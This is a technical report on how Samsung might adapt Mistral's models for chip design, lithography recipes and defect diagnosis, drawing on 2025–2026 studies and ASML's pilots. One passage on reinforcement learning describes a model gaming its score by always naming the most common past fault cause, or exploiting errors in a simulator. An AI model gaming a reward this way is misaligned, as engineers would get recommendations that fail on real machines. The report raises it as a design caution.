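Before any training, a company has to collect its manuals, fault reports, code and machine logs. It then has to remove duplicates, outdated versions and scanning errors so that later steps use reliable information. Engineers also have to label some of the material, for example by recording the confirmed cause of each past fault.

In *ChipLingo*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) adapted models to electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design chips. They gathered more than 200,000 pages covering over 50 EDA programs. Their records of engineers' questions and answers were often incomplete or too informal to train on, so they had a stronger AI model rewrite them and kept about 40,000 examples. Samsung could not safely send its fault reports to an outside model for rewriting, but it could use a general version of Mistral Large on its own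 servers.

Machine logs are harder to use than documents. A sensor that takes one reading a second produces 86,400 a day, and an etching machine may have a hundred sensors, which together produce 8.6 million readings, more than even Large 4 can take in at once. An ordinary statistics program can first reduce them to a sentence such as "gas flow in step 12 fell 3 per cent below normal at 14:05", but the language model will not receive any small but important change that the program leaves out.

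Gaps in the training data can also make the adapted model less accurate. *A Generalizable Framework for Building Executable Domain-Specific LLMs under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes TCADGPT, a model for software that simulates how transistors work and how fabs make them. The first training set mostly covered how to operate the software. A model trained on it answered only 10.6 per cent of physics questions correctly and often replied with commands instead. A second set, generated from technical keywords in the same kinds of documents, raised the score to 92.4 per cent.

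### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but from the company's own text. It picks up the company's abbreviations, fault codes and recurring facts. This step needs the most data, often billions of tokens, but nobody has to write example answers for it.

Large 3 uses 41 billion weights per token, compared with ChipNeMo's 70 billion, so training it on the same 24 billion tokens would take roughly 12,000 processor-hours on A100s. The actual figure would be somewhat higher because processors lose time passing tokens between experts. Memory is a bigger obstacle because full training typically needs about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, how to adjust it, and a record of recent adjustments. For Large 3, that comes to 10.8 terabytes, which would require at least 77 H200s.

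Training on specialised text can make a model worse at other things. Li and colleagues adapted an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to electronic design automation (EDA), and its average score on three general tests fell from 70.7 to 63.3. When they left the lower layers unchanged and trained only some of the others, it fell only to 68.0, and the model learned nearly as much about EDA.

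The order of training also matters. Nvidia's team tried continued pretraining on a version of Llama 2 that Meta had already trained to hold conversations, and the model became useless for their tasks. Mistral lists a base version of Large 3 without that conversational training, so Samsung could start with that version.

Facts in the weights also go out of date. If the fab changes a recipe, the model may keep giving the old settings until someone retrains it. It may also repeat confidential text from its training data, which is one reason to keep the trained weights in-house.

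### Fine-tuning on worked answers

A model that has only learned to predict a company's documents may respond to a fault report by writing another fault report. Fine-tuning on questions paired with good answers teaches it to help the engineer, for example by listing likely causes, giving the evidence for each and suggesting a measurement that would tell them apart. Fine-tuning takes far less data than continued pretraining, but experienced engineers have to write or check the answers.

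Nvidia's team trained a model on only about 1,400 chip-design examples, mixed with 128,000 general conversations. The chip-design examples improved the model's scripts for design software by 18 per cent. But when the team repeated them several times, the model began to memorise them and gave the memorised answers to unrelated questions.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It leaves the original table of weights *W* unchanged and trains two much thinner tables, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

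*W′ = W + BA*

ApX lists the width of Large 3's layers as 7,168. A square table with that many rows and columns has 51.4 million weights. If *A* and *B* are each 16 numbers wide, they have about 229,000 weights between them, or 0.4 per cent as many. Samsung could use such pairs to give each foundry customer its own small addition to a shared model.

But LoRA seems to teach a model less new knowledge than full training does. On Li and colleagues' EDA questions, the unadapted Qwen3 model scored 26.9 per cent, the LoRA version 46.8 and the fully trained version 61.0. Nvidia's team also found a large gap between LoRA and full training. LoRA may therefore suit a model that only has to learn a style of answer or a report format and gets its facts from documents.

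### Reinforcement learning with checkable results

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The model can find methods that are not in any worked answer. Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks and a reliable way to check the results.

Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, from 28 to 41 per cent. Programming suits this method because a computer can run and check the code within seconds or minutes.

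A fab cannot check a new recipe quickly or cheaply, since a wafer may take months to finish and costs thousands of dollars. Samsung could instead score a model's answers against past faults whose causes its engineers have confirmed, or against a simulation. But if one type of pump caused 40 per cent of the past faults, a model could score 40 per cent by always giving that pump as the cause. A model trained against a simulation may exploit errors in it and recommend settings that fail on a real machine.

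Wang and colleagues used a related method that does not need the model to make its own attempts. They took about 800 working scripts supplied with a simulation program, generated variations, and paired each correct script with one containing a deliberate mistake, such as a number ten times too large. They then trained TCADGPT to prefer the correct script. Afterwards, 80 per cent of its scripts passed the program's syntax check, which tests whether the program can read a script but not whether the script describes the transistor the engineer asked for.

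### Retrieving documents

Retrieval gives the model relevant documents with each question, as in the etching machine example in the section on Samsung's servers. It adds current facts without changing the model's weights, and the engineer can check the answer against the source. Retrieval needs a well-organised collection of documents and a search program that recognises the company's terms.

Nvidia's team divided 1,800 documents into 67,000 short passages and gave the model the eight that best matched each question. They also trained the search program on 3,000 questions about chip design, which made it find the right passage twice as often. Supplying passages raised GPT-4's score by 1.68 points out of 7 and ChipNeMo's by 0.56. ChipNeMo probably gained less because it had already learned some of the facts in training.

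The search often failed when the answer was spread over several passages or the question used different words from the document. Liu and colleagues note that engineers' real questions tend to be like this.

Continued pretraining can also make a model worse at using documents. Before Li and colleagues trained their Qwen3 model, it scored 24.5 per cent without a document and 31.8 per cent with one containing the correct answer. After continued pretraining, it scored 48.2 per cent without the document and only 42.7 per cent with it, because it tended to rely on what it had memorised. They corrected this by training it on questions accompanied by helpful, irrelevant or incomplete documents. It then scored 59.7 per cent without the right document and 64.8 per cent with it. If Samsung trained Mistral Large on its recipes without this step, the model might ignore a newer recipe that the search had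 found.

### Connecting engineering software

A language model calculates poorly and cannot access live data by itself. Engineers can let it send commands to other programs, such as a database of test results or a simulator. The model writes a command in a fixed format, and the other program runs it and returns the result as text. The model needs descriptions of the available commands and examples of their correct use.

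Models often get the commands wrong. When asked how to define a new dopant (a substance added to silicon to change how it conducts), TCADGPT gave a command that does not exist. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on several EDA programs sometimes used one program's commands for another.

If the model invents a command, the program usually returns an error message, which the model can read before trying again. A valid command with a wrong number is more dangerous because the program will carry it out. A fab can limit the damage by giving the model read-only access at first, and later requiring an engineer to approve any change to a machine.

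### Testing on new cases

Finally, the company tests the model on cases it kept out of the training data. This shows whether the model has learned something general or only memorised past reports. The test needs questions with confirmed answers, and enough of them to separate a real improvement from luck.

One broken valve may produce fifty similar fault reports. If some of them are in the training data and others in the test, the model can recall the cause, which makes the test a poor measure of how well it diagnoses new faults. Samsung could avoid this by training on faults up to a certain date and testing on later ones, which is also closer to how engineers would use the model.

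Small tests can be misleading too. Wang and colleagues tested TCADGPT's scripts on only 20 instructions, and 16 passed. That is a success rate of 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. Li and colleagues used thousands of questions but had another language model grade the answers. In a sample they checked by hand, the grades mostly agreed with human judgement.

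The company has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the documents or the search program, because a change that improves results on one task can worsen them on another.

### Do adapted models still beat general ones?

ChipNeMo outperformed GPT-4 three years ago, and general models have improved a lot since then. Two studies from 2026 provide newer evidence, but neither settles whether adapted models still outperform general ones.

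Training raised the score of Li and colleagues' larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on their EDA questions from the original Qwen3 model's 36.3 per cent to 70.0 per cent. This only brought it roughly level with general models that had no special training in EDA. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.1 per cent. None of the models appears to have been given any documents in the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

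DeepSeek V3.2 may be a more useful comparison for Samsung. It is an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, almost the same size as Mistral Large 3, and it scored 56.3 per cent, lower than Li and colleagues' adapted model with 8 billion weights. Training on chip data may thus improve a large open-weight model a lot, or Samsung may be able to use a much smaller and cheaper model for narrow tasks.

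Wang and colleagues did test retrieval, on 264 questions about simulation software:

| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, unadapted | 24.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| TCADGPT, adapted from Llama 3.1 | 85.6% | 64.0% |

TCADGPT performed best by a wide margin without documents, but slightly worse than DeepSeek V3 with them. In one case, it copied the numbers of two equations from a manual instead of explaining the equations correctly, as it had done without documents. It had not received the training that restored this ability in Li and colleagues' model.

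The general models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about models from late 2026. The test also favours TCADGPT, which was trained on 1.5 million questions and answers generated from the software's manuals and textbooks. A stronger general model with a better search program might look up the same facts while answering.

Neither study compares an adapted model with a leading 2026 model that can search the same documents. Samsung does not want to send its recipes to a closed model, so it only has to decide whether an adapted Mistral model outperforms an unadapted one with good retrieval by enough to justify the cost of training. Retrieval is cheaper and easier to update, so it would make sense to try it first and train the model only for tasks it still does badly with retrieval.

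### Mistral's Forge

VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* reported that Mistral launched Forge, a product for training customised models, in March 2026.

Forge covers most of the steps above. According to Mistral's *Forge* product page, customers can generate artificial training examples, including cases that are rare in real data. They can continue a model's pretraining, fine-tune it fully or with LoRA, and apply reinforcement learning. Forge also records every version of the model and its data, tests new versions for lost abilities, and lets the customer return to an older one. The finished model can run on the customer's own computers.

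In a fab, these functions would help if a new version of the model began to misread one machine's fault codes. Engineers could go back to the previous version and find out which data had changed. Artificial examples are riskier because a model that generates an example of a rare fault may get the physics wrong, and the model Samsung is training could then learn the error.

Mistral says it built Large 4 with the same training system it offers through Forge. Its page on custom models mentions more than ten AI laboratories that it has set up jointly with other organisations. A joint laboratory would fit the Korean reports that Samsung and Mistral will develop their models together. The Forge page shows ASML's logo among those of its customers but gives no results from chipmaking.

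Samsung has not published how it will adapt Mistral's models. It could do anything from adding document search to retraining all of Mistral Large's weights.

### Samsung's Nvidia computers

Samsung's AI factory of more than 50,000 GPUs, which Nvidia announced on 31 October 2025, should have enough computing power for any of these methods. Mistral trained Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 H200 GPUs and Large 4 on 3,800 newer processors. Samsung plans to connect the factory directly to chip production.

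Nvidia says the system will combine data from machines and production lines to predict when equipment needs maintenance and to improve processes. Samsung is also building digital twins, detailed computer simulations of its fabs, to plan operations, detect unusual events and manage the movement of materials. Other GPUs speed up chip-design software and the calculations behind lithography, which Nvidia says now run 20 times as fast.

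Little of this work requires a language model. The Nvidia announcement mentions Samsung's own AI models but not Mistral's, and Samsung's announcement of the Mistral partnership does not mention the Nvidia system. The Nvidia computers would still be an obvious place to run Mistral's models.

A hundred copies of Large 3, with eight GPUs each, would need 800 of the system's 50,000 GPUs, or 1.6 per cent. How much each copy could handle would depend on the type of GPU. The only one that Nvidia names for Samsung's data centres is the RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 gigabytes of memory. Eight of these could hold Large 3 at one byte per weight with about 90 gigabytes to spare, enough for only a limited number of long conversations at once.

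## How can such a model help design chips and prepare lithography?

Engineers describe digital circuits as text in a hardware description language such as Verilog, so a language model can help with much of the design work. These languages resemble programming languages but describe parts that all work at the same time. Once the design is finished, other engineers have to alter the pattern on the photomask so that it prints correctly. Mistral has already worked on this task with ASML.

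### Design tasks for a language model

The most obvious task is writing circuit code. An engineer describes a circuit block in ordinary language, and the model writes register-transfer level (RTL) code for it, which specifies the values the circuit stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. A synthesis program then turns the code into logic gates.

A model can also write the testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If they differ, the model can use the simulator's report to trace the wrong output to the faulty line. It can write scripts for the design software too, as ChipNeMo did at Nvidia.

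At Samsung, these abilities would mainly help the System LSI Business, which designs phone processors, and the teams that design the base dies of HBM stacks. They would help less with DRAM, because engineers draw a memory cell once and repeat it billions of times, and much of the circuitry around the cells is analogue, which RTL code does not describe.

### From a specification to a working block

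Suppose an engineer needs a small block that counts errors in a memory chip. The specification has three sentences: "At each clock tick, add one to the count if the error signal is on. Stop at 15. Return to zero if the clear signal is on." The model's first version contains these lines:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (clear)      count <= 4'd0;
  else if (error) count <= count + 4'd1;
```

The count has four bits, so it can hold the numbers from 0 to 15.

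1. A lint program, which looks for invalid or suspicious code, finds nothing wrong.
2. The testbench clears the counter and sends 20 errors in a row. After the fifteenth the count is 15, as it should be. After the sixteenth the testbench expects 15 again, but the simulated circuit shows 0, because four bits cannot hold 16 and the counter starts over.
3. The model receives the mismatch and the signal values around it. It changes the last condition to `error && count != 4'd15`, so that the counter stops at 15.
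4. The new version passes the test, and the synthesis program turns it into gates.

The testbench found the fault only because it sent more than 15 errors. With ten, the first version would have passed.

The specification also does not cover the case where both signals are on at the same tick. The code clears the counter and does not count the error. An engineer who wanted that error counted would have to notice the problem, because a checker can only compare the code with a statement of what it should do. If the same model writes both the code and the testbench, both will probably contain the same assumption.

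This block has 16 possible counts and four combinations of inputs, so a program could test all 64 cases. A block that stores 100 bits has more than 10³⁰ possible states, far too many to simulate. Formal verification programs can prove mathematically that a property holds in every state, but an engineer still has to write down the right property, and a proof for a large block can take too long.

Even published benchmarks contain mistakes. *GateTruth* (2026) checks benchmarks for circuit code with mutation testing, in which a program adds errors to a correct design to see whether the tests detect them. One supposedly correct design, a divider, failed its testbench before any errors were added. The testbench's expected answer for 123 ÷ 123 was correctly 1, but the divider gave a different answer. Samsung could use mutation testing on its own proven designs to check whether testbenches written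 by a model are good enough.

### Benchmark scores

VerilogEval is a common benchmark for writing circuit code. Its human-written version has 156 problems, described in English, that range from simple logic to parts of processors, according to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026). An answer counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's testbench.

*LLM4RTL* (2026) tested five small open-weight coding models, each with about 7 billion weights, on these problems. *EstRTL* (2026) used larger models and guided them with an estimate of what the circuit should do.

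| Study | Model | Correct on the first try | Correct within five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM4RTL* | StarCoder2, the weakest of the five | 10% | 25% |
| *LLM4RTL* | Qwen2.5-Coder, the strongest of the five | 36% | 48% |
| *EstRTL* | DeepSeek-Chat with the added guidance | 76% | Not given |

Five tries raise Qwen2.5-Coder's success rate from 36 per cent to only 48 per cent. If all the problems were equally hard for it, five tries would produce a correct answer about 90 per cent of the time. The gap means that the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so asking it again does little for the hard ones.

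Telling the model what went wrong helps more. *VeriTrace* (2026) summarises earlier work in which several AI agents share the task and use a simulator, and concludes that this is much more reliable than a single attempt. One such system, VerilogCoder, traces a wrong output back through the circuit to show the model which signals caused it. Another, ACE-RTL, pairs a model specialised in circuit code with a stronger general one and records the fixes they have already tried. An adapted Mistral model could serve as either the specialised model or the general one.

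Real code must also pass checks other than simulation. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) tested code from open-weight models with lint, simulation and synthesis, without fine-tuning the models. Models of all sizes had trouble with complex state machines, which are circuits that move between fixed states such as "idle", "reading" and "writing". But code from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, passed nearly as many simulations as code from a Llama model with 8 billion. This suggests that the procedure around a model can matter as much as its size.

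Newer benchmarks come closer to engineers' daily work. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025), or CVDP, has 783 problems written by human experts, in 13 categories of design and testing. In 166 of them, the model has to work as an agent with several files and tools. *ChipCraftBrain* used only 302 of the 783 problems to test its own system, and left out those on writing testbenches because they need a commercial simulator. A score on part of a benchmark may therefore leave out the tasks that are hardest to automate. The 302 problems also average only 43 lines of code, while a phone processor can take millions.

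*RTL-BenchLS* (2026) uses a stricter check than a testbench. A formal verification program has to prove that the model's circuit behaves exactly like the original. The paper divides the benchmark into 20 parts and compares eight models, including a version of Mistral Large, on the first. Samsung could run its adapted model on the other 19, which are freely available.

Many of these studies used small models or older ones such as GPT-4o, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score much higher. The scores are therefore more useful for showing which kinds of task are difficult than for measuring how well current models perform.

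### From code to layout

After synthesis, other programs place the gates on the chip and connect them with wires. These programs have many settings, and a full run can take hours. *ORFS-agent* (2025) describes an LLM that reads the logs of earlier runs and chooses the next settings for a set of open-source design programs. The LLM could find better settings in fewer runs than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing the next settings to try.

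The finished layout must also follow design rules, such as a minimum distance between wires, so that the fab can make it reliably. Ordinary software corrects most violations but leaves some for engineers. *AgentDRC* (2026) tested a group of LLM agents on violations that such software had not resolved. The agents fixed up to 30.4 per cent of them on the first try and up to 55.7 per cent within five tries.

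The failures would waste time but are unlikely to reach the factory, since the rule checker finds any violation that remains. A bad fix could still cause problems this checker does not test for. For example, a longer wire may keep the required distance from its neighbours but slow the signal.

### Optical proximity correction

Light blurs very small patterns when a lithography machine projects them onto a wafer. Corners come out rounded, lines end too short, and a line with close neighbours may print at a different width from one that stands alone. In optical proximity correction (OPC), software changes the shapes on the photomask to compensate. It may lengthen a line, add small squares to its corners or move an edge by a few nanometres. It can also place thin bars beside an isolated line. The bars are too narrow to print, but they make the line print more consistently.

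Suppose a line prints 10 nanometres short at one end. Extending it on the mask by about 10 nanometres may fix this, but if another line is nearby, the two could touch and cause a short circuit. The software therefore simulates the printed pattern, adjusts the mask and simulates the pattern again.

Engineers judge the result by the edge placement error, the distance between where an edge should be and where it prints. At a point *p* on the intended edge,

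*error = (q − p) · n*

where *q* is the corresponding point on the printed edge and *n* is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the intended edge. The sign shows whether the edge has moved outwards or inwards. Engineers watch the largest error on the chip as well as the average, because a single break or short circuit can ruin it.

### Why an OPC recipe takes long to tune

An OPC recipe is a set of instructions for the correction software, not for a machine in the fab. According to *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the general settings may take only a few dozen lines, but the rest of the recipe can have thousands or tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular patterns.

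Engineers write a separate recipe for each manufacturing process and each layer of the chip. When a simulation or a test chip shows a large error, they study the shapes around it, write a rule that recognises similar shapes, and specify the correction. The software then applies the rule wherever those shapes occur. The new rule may create an error elsewhere or interfere with an older rule, so the engineers have to test the recipe again. The reasons for old rules are often scattered among logs, code and people's memories.

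The calculation itself is also slow. Gong, Chen and colleagues cut its runtime by more than 85 per cent for memory chips in *Optimizing EUV OPC runtime and pattern fidelity in DRAM manufacturing* (2025). Their method uses the repeated patterns in memory and does not rely on a language model, so Samsung may be able to speed up this part of the work for its most profitable products without Mistral.

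### Testing an LLM on OPC recipes

A language model may be more useful for writing and revising the rules. *VPEvolve* gives an LLM agent manuals, tools for analysing the layout and access to Siemens' commercial Calibre software. The agent changes the recipe, runs the software, measures the errors and records what it has learned for the next attempt. The harness keeps a new recipe only if it reduces the largest error and leaves both the average error and the sensitivity to focus and exposure no more than 2 per cent worse than at the start.

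The researchers tested it on 20 small squares of chip layout, each 10 micrometres wide. Ten came from the layer that forms the transistors' gates and ten from the lowest layer of metal wiring. Each method had ten trials per square.

| Method | Average largest error, gate layer | Average largest error, metal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 nm | 22.1 nm |
| Bayesian optimisation | 17.9 nm | 21.8 nm |
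| ReAct, the best general agent method | 16.5 nm | 17.8 nm |
| *VPEvolve* without a memory of earlier trials | 8.1 nm | 16.1 nm |
| *VPEvolve* | 5.4 nm | 15.7 nm |

Most of the improvement remained when the agent had no record of its earlier trials, so much of the benefit may come from the engineering guidance that the researchers gave it at the start. This would suit Samsung, whose engineers have years of OPC experience, but the company would need to write that experience down as well as buy a model.

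The main tests used Qwen3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, on four H100 processors. Six other models also reduced the errors. Google's open-weight Gemma did best on the gate layer, ahead of versions of Claude and GPT that ran with their reasoning switched off. None of the tests used a Mistral model, but the results suggest a company does not need the strongest closed model for this task.

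The experiment was far easier than Samsung's real work. The layouts came from an academic kit for a 45-nanometre process, which is much coarser than the processes used for current memory chips. The researchers measured errors in a simulation and printed no wafers. They also scored each recipe on the same small square they had used to tune it, so the results do not show whether the new rules would work on the rest of a chip.

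Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent OPC Engineer Assistant for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, instead used reinforcement learning to search for good settings, and an AI agent that handles both text and images to summarise the results as a recipe. Because the language model does not have to find the corrections itself, it can do less damage by guessing.

### ASML's work with Mistral

ASML is the closest precedent for Samsung's partnership. It sells OPC software as well as lithography machines, and began working with Mistral when it invested in the company in September 2025. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes an agreement to explore using AI models in its products, research and operations, aiming for faster development and better lithography systems. In *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, ASML's finance chief writes that Mistral's language model supports software coding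 at ASML.

In April 2026, Mistral (2026) listed three initial uses at ASML: agents that make software more reliable and detect problems early, analysis of machine logs to find the causes of faults, and automated technical documentation. The list did not include OPC. A month later, Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026) added that ASML had begun working with Mistral on part design, control systems, and surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slow simulations. Mistral stated only an "intent to demonstrate" the value of AI in this work. It also develops separate physics models, so success with surrogate models would not necessarily mean that Mistral Large is good at engineering.

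ASML (2026) published the fullest account in June, after its AI programme lead, Arnaud Hubaux, spoke at Mistral's summit in Paris. It reported that ASML and Mistral were improving OPC recipes and finding solutions faster. In January 2026, ASML completed "early validation" of its first generative AI feature with a customer. The feature is probably a tool for writing or improving recipes, because ASML mentions it in its description of OPC.

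| ASML's use of AI | Mistral's part | Published result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPC recipes | Joint work | Early validation with one customer | Not stated |
| Diagnosis of faults in ASML's machines | Joint pilots | Certain errors identified more than 70% faster, with equal accuracy | Engineers' accuracy; the basis for the speed is not stated |
| Inspection with electron beams | Joint work | Faster inspection, without a figure | Not stated |
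| Settings of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light source | None mentioned | More light power at the wafer in early tests at a customer | Not stated |

ASML made or reported all these measurements itself, and it owns part of Mistral, which gives it a reason to present the company favourably. It did not name the customer that validated the generative AI feature or give any figures for time saved or errors. "Early validation" could mean anything from a simulation of a few patterns to a test on printed wafers.

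The diagnostic result is more specific but still hard to interpret. "70% faster" could mean that a ten-hour diagnosis now takes three hours (70 per cent less time) or nearly six (1.7 times the speed). ASML also measured only certain errors, in early pilots, and did not publish how many faults the pilots covered.

장 mentions the light source, which uses a powerful laser to produce EUV light, alongside the work with Mistral. AI helps engineers calibrate the source's settings with less trial and error. Brighter light can shorten exposures, so the machine may process more wafers per hour. But ASML does not credit this result to Mistral, and it was using AI long before the two companies became partners. ASML's *Larry Luo* describes Newron, an OPC product based on deep learning, which trains networks with many layers. Newron learns to correct mask shapes and is not a language model.

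### What ASML's results mean for Samsung

ASML's pilots suggest that Mistral's technology can help engineers find faults in complicated machines that produce terabytes of data. But ASML reported the speed of diagnosis, not its effect on the number of working chips.

Faster diagnosis also shortens only part of a stoppage. If a machine is out of use for 24 hours and engineers spend ten of them finding the fault, cutting those ten hours to three brings the machine back after 17 hours. The other 14 hours are spent waiting for parts, repairing the machine and testing it, and the model does not shorten them.

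A better OPC recipe could affect yield more directly, by removing places where a pattern often prints badly. ASML has not reported such an improvement. If ASML's new feature works well, Samsung may be able to buy it as part of ASML's software instead of developing its own. Samsung's work with Mistral would then be more useful in areas that ASML's products don't cover, or where Samsung does not want to share its patterns with ASML.

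ASML expects AI's effect on chipmaking to take 10 to 15 years to unfold, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026).

### Samsung's 20-fold speed-up in lithography

The 20-fold speed-up that Samsung and Nvidia reported predates the Mistral deal by nearly a year. It came from adding cuLitho, Nvidia's software library for lithography calculations, to Samsung's OPC system and running it on GPUs. Nvidia also reported a 20-fold speed-up in simulations of transistors and manufacturing steps.

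This result came from running OPC software on GPUs, without a language model. The software calculates how light will pass through an enormous number of shapes, and it can work on many small areas of the mask at once. GPUs are good at this because they perform thousands of similar calculations in parallel. They speed up the calculation, but engineers still have to decide which rules to put in the recipe. Nvidia did not state what it compared the GPUs with. If it compared one GPU with one ordinary processor, the cost saving would be smaller than 20-fold, because GPUs are more expensive.

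The two kinds of improvement can add up. Suppose a recipe needs ten rounds of revision, and each round takes 20 hours of calculation and 20 hours of engineers' work.

| Change | Time for ten rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 400 hours |
| A language model halves the engineers' work | 300 hours |
| GPUs make the calculation 20 times as fast | 210 hours |
| Both | 110 hours |

Fast calculations are especially useful for an AI agent, which learns about a recipe by trying it. *VPEvolve* ran the OPC software 220 times for 20 tiny squares of layout, including a final check of each recipe. Samsung could run many more trials on a full chip if each took one hour instead of 20.

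## How can such a model help find defects and raise yield?

### What fewer defects are worth

Defects reduce yield by ruining the chips they land on. The simplest model of yield assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single one is enough to ruin a chip. The yield is then

*Y = exp(−A·D)*

where *A* is the area of the chip, *D* is the defect density (the average number of defects per unit of area), and exp is the exponential function.

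For a chip of 1 cm², a density of 0.5 defects per cm² gives a yield of about 61 per cent. Cutting the density to 0.4 raises the yield to about 67 per cent. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 600 such chips, so the fab gets about 402 working chips from it instead of 364, for almost the same processing cost. The gain is greater for larger chips. At 4 cm², the same improvement raises the yield from 13.5 to 20.2 per cent, which means about 50 per cent more working chips.

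The formula leaves out the repair of memory chips. A DRAM chip contains spare rows and columns of memory cells, and after testing, the fab can switch them in to replace faulty ones. If the spares could fix any single defect, only chips with two or more would fail, and the yield would be

*Y = exp(−A·D) × (1 + A·D)*

Reducing the density from 0.5 to 0.4 would then raise the yield from 91 to 94 per cent. The simple formula therefore exaggerates what Samsung would gain on its most profitable products. Faults do more damage in HBM, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99 per cent chance of surviving assembly, 89 per cent of stacks work, and raising that chance to 99.5 per cent increases the share of working stacks to 94 per cent.

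Real defects also cluster. A scratch may destroy ten neighbouring chips and leave the rest of the wafer clean, so the yield is higher than the formula predicts for the same number of defects. Some defects land where they do no harm. Some chips fail without any visible defect, for example because a slightly too thick layer makes the transistors too slow.

### The tools fabs already use

| Tool | What it examines | What it can find | Main weakness |
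|---|---|---|---|
| Image inspection | Pictures of the wafer | Particles, scratches, broken lines | Shows the damage but often not its cause |
| Sensor-based fault detection | Readings from a machine while it works | Unusual pressure, temperature or power | Also flags harmless changes |
| Virtual metrology | Machine data, used to predict a measurement | Wafers whose film is probably too thick or thin | Loses accuracy when the machine changes |
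| Statistical process control | Measurements plotted over time | Sudden jumps and slow trends | Reacts only after the process has moved |

In image inspection, an optical scanner looks for defects after certain steps. If it finds too many, the fab sends the wafer to an electron microscope for a closer look (Kaushik, 2026, *SemiFA*). Electrical tests later produce a wafer map, which marks the chips that failed. The pattern of failures is a clue to the cause. A ring may come from uneven etching, and a thin line from a scratch.

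Fault-detection software checks the machine itself. AMD describes an AIBIZ product, which uses processors AMD sells, that analyses how temperature and pressure readings in an etching chamber vary together, since two readings may each be normal while their combination is abnormal.

Virtual metrology uses machine data to predict measurements that the fab has no time to make. SK hynix measured only a small share of its wafers precisely, and each took tens of minutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Transformed Yields... The Future of Manufacturing Shown by Hynix*. Since 2022 it has used software from its partner Gauss Labs to make these predictions. SK hynix reports that they also reveal differences between machines that do the same job, which it could not see from so few measurements.

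Statistical process control sets limits for a measurement's normal range, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. If measurements follow a bell curve, about 0.27 per cent fall outside those limits by chance, even when the process is stable. A fab that takes 10,000 measurements a day would get about 27 false alarms a day. TSMC monitors its control charts with software that gives early warning of abnormal yields.

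These tools produce far more data than engineers can read. For a student project on DRAM production, the University of Washington lists about 170 million rows of sensor readings in each dataset, 2 million rows of process measurements and 45,000 rows of final electrical results. That is nearly 3,800 rows of sensor readings for every row on how the finished device performed.

### What a language model adds

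An LLM would be a slow and expensive way to check 170 million sensor readings, and ordinary statistics do it more reliably. A fab with a good image classifier would also gain little by replacing it with an LLM. *OmniVinci* (2025) reports that Nvidia's model of the same name, which handles text, images and sound, correctly identified 98.1 per cent of patterns on a public set of wafer maps, compared with 97.6 per cent for an earlier Nvidia model trained for the task.

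The language model becomes useful once one of these tools flags a problem. An engineer then has to work out what the bad wafers have in common from evidence scattered across the production database, machine logs, maintenance notes and old fault reports. The model can read the written records, query the other tools, suggest causes that fit the results, and draft a work order or recipe change for the engineer to approve.

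One tool the model could query is a statistical method that Idé and Miyaguchi developed at IBM and described in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (2025). For each stage of a wafer's route, the method estimates the best result the wafer could still achieve. If that estimate gets much worse after one step, the step is a likely cause of the defects. They tested the method on real wafer histories. It scores each step, and a language model could then look up what happened to the machine that performed that step.

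Kaushik's experiment gives some support for combining data sources. In the system, a language model writes a fault report from a defect image, machine data and similar past cases. Adding the machine data and past cases to the image raised the quality of the model's reasoning about causes by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, and the machine data helped more. However, another AI model gave the scores, and the system includes a simulator for sites without real fab equipment.

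A language model cannot find a fault that no instrument recorded. Samsung and SK hynix are both buying new inspection and analysis equipment, according to *삼성·SK, 반도체 수율 확보 총력…'분석실' 대거 업그레이드* (권, 2026). In October 2026, the Electronic Times reported that Samsung had also asked its equipment suppliers, including ASML and Applied Materials, to add AI that detects machine faults early. Samsung may therefore use Mistral's models partly to coordinate other companies' tools.

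### One excursion from alarm to fix

Engineers call a sudden rise in defects or drop in yield an excursion. Suppose a fab makes 1 cm² logic chips and normally has 0.4 defects per cm². Inspection after an etching step then finds 0.9. By the simple formula, the expected yield of these wafers falls from 67 to 41 per cent.

1. **Alarm.** The control chart crosses its limit, and the factory software stops the batch of 25 wafers from moving to the next step.
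2. **Pattern.** The image software finds that the extra defects form a ring near the wafer's edge.
3. **Shared history.** The language model queries the production database. Six recent batches have the ring, and all six went through chamber B of one etching machine. Of 30 normal batches, only three used that chamber, all before Sunday.
4. **Records.** The model searches the logs and finds that on Sunday a technician replaced the edge ring, a part that surrounds the wafer during etching. Since then, the radio power reflected inside the chamber has risen by 4 per cent, too little to set off an alarm. A two-year-old report describes the same pattern after someone had fitted the part too high.
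5. **Possible causes.** The model suggests a badly fitted edge ring, a gas leak or an earlier fault in lithography, with a check for each. The database makes lithography unlikely, because batches that used the same lithography machine but a different etching chamber are normal.
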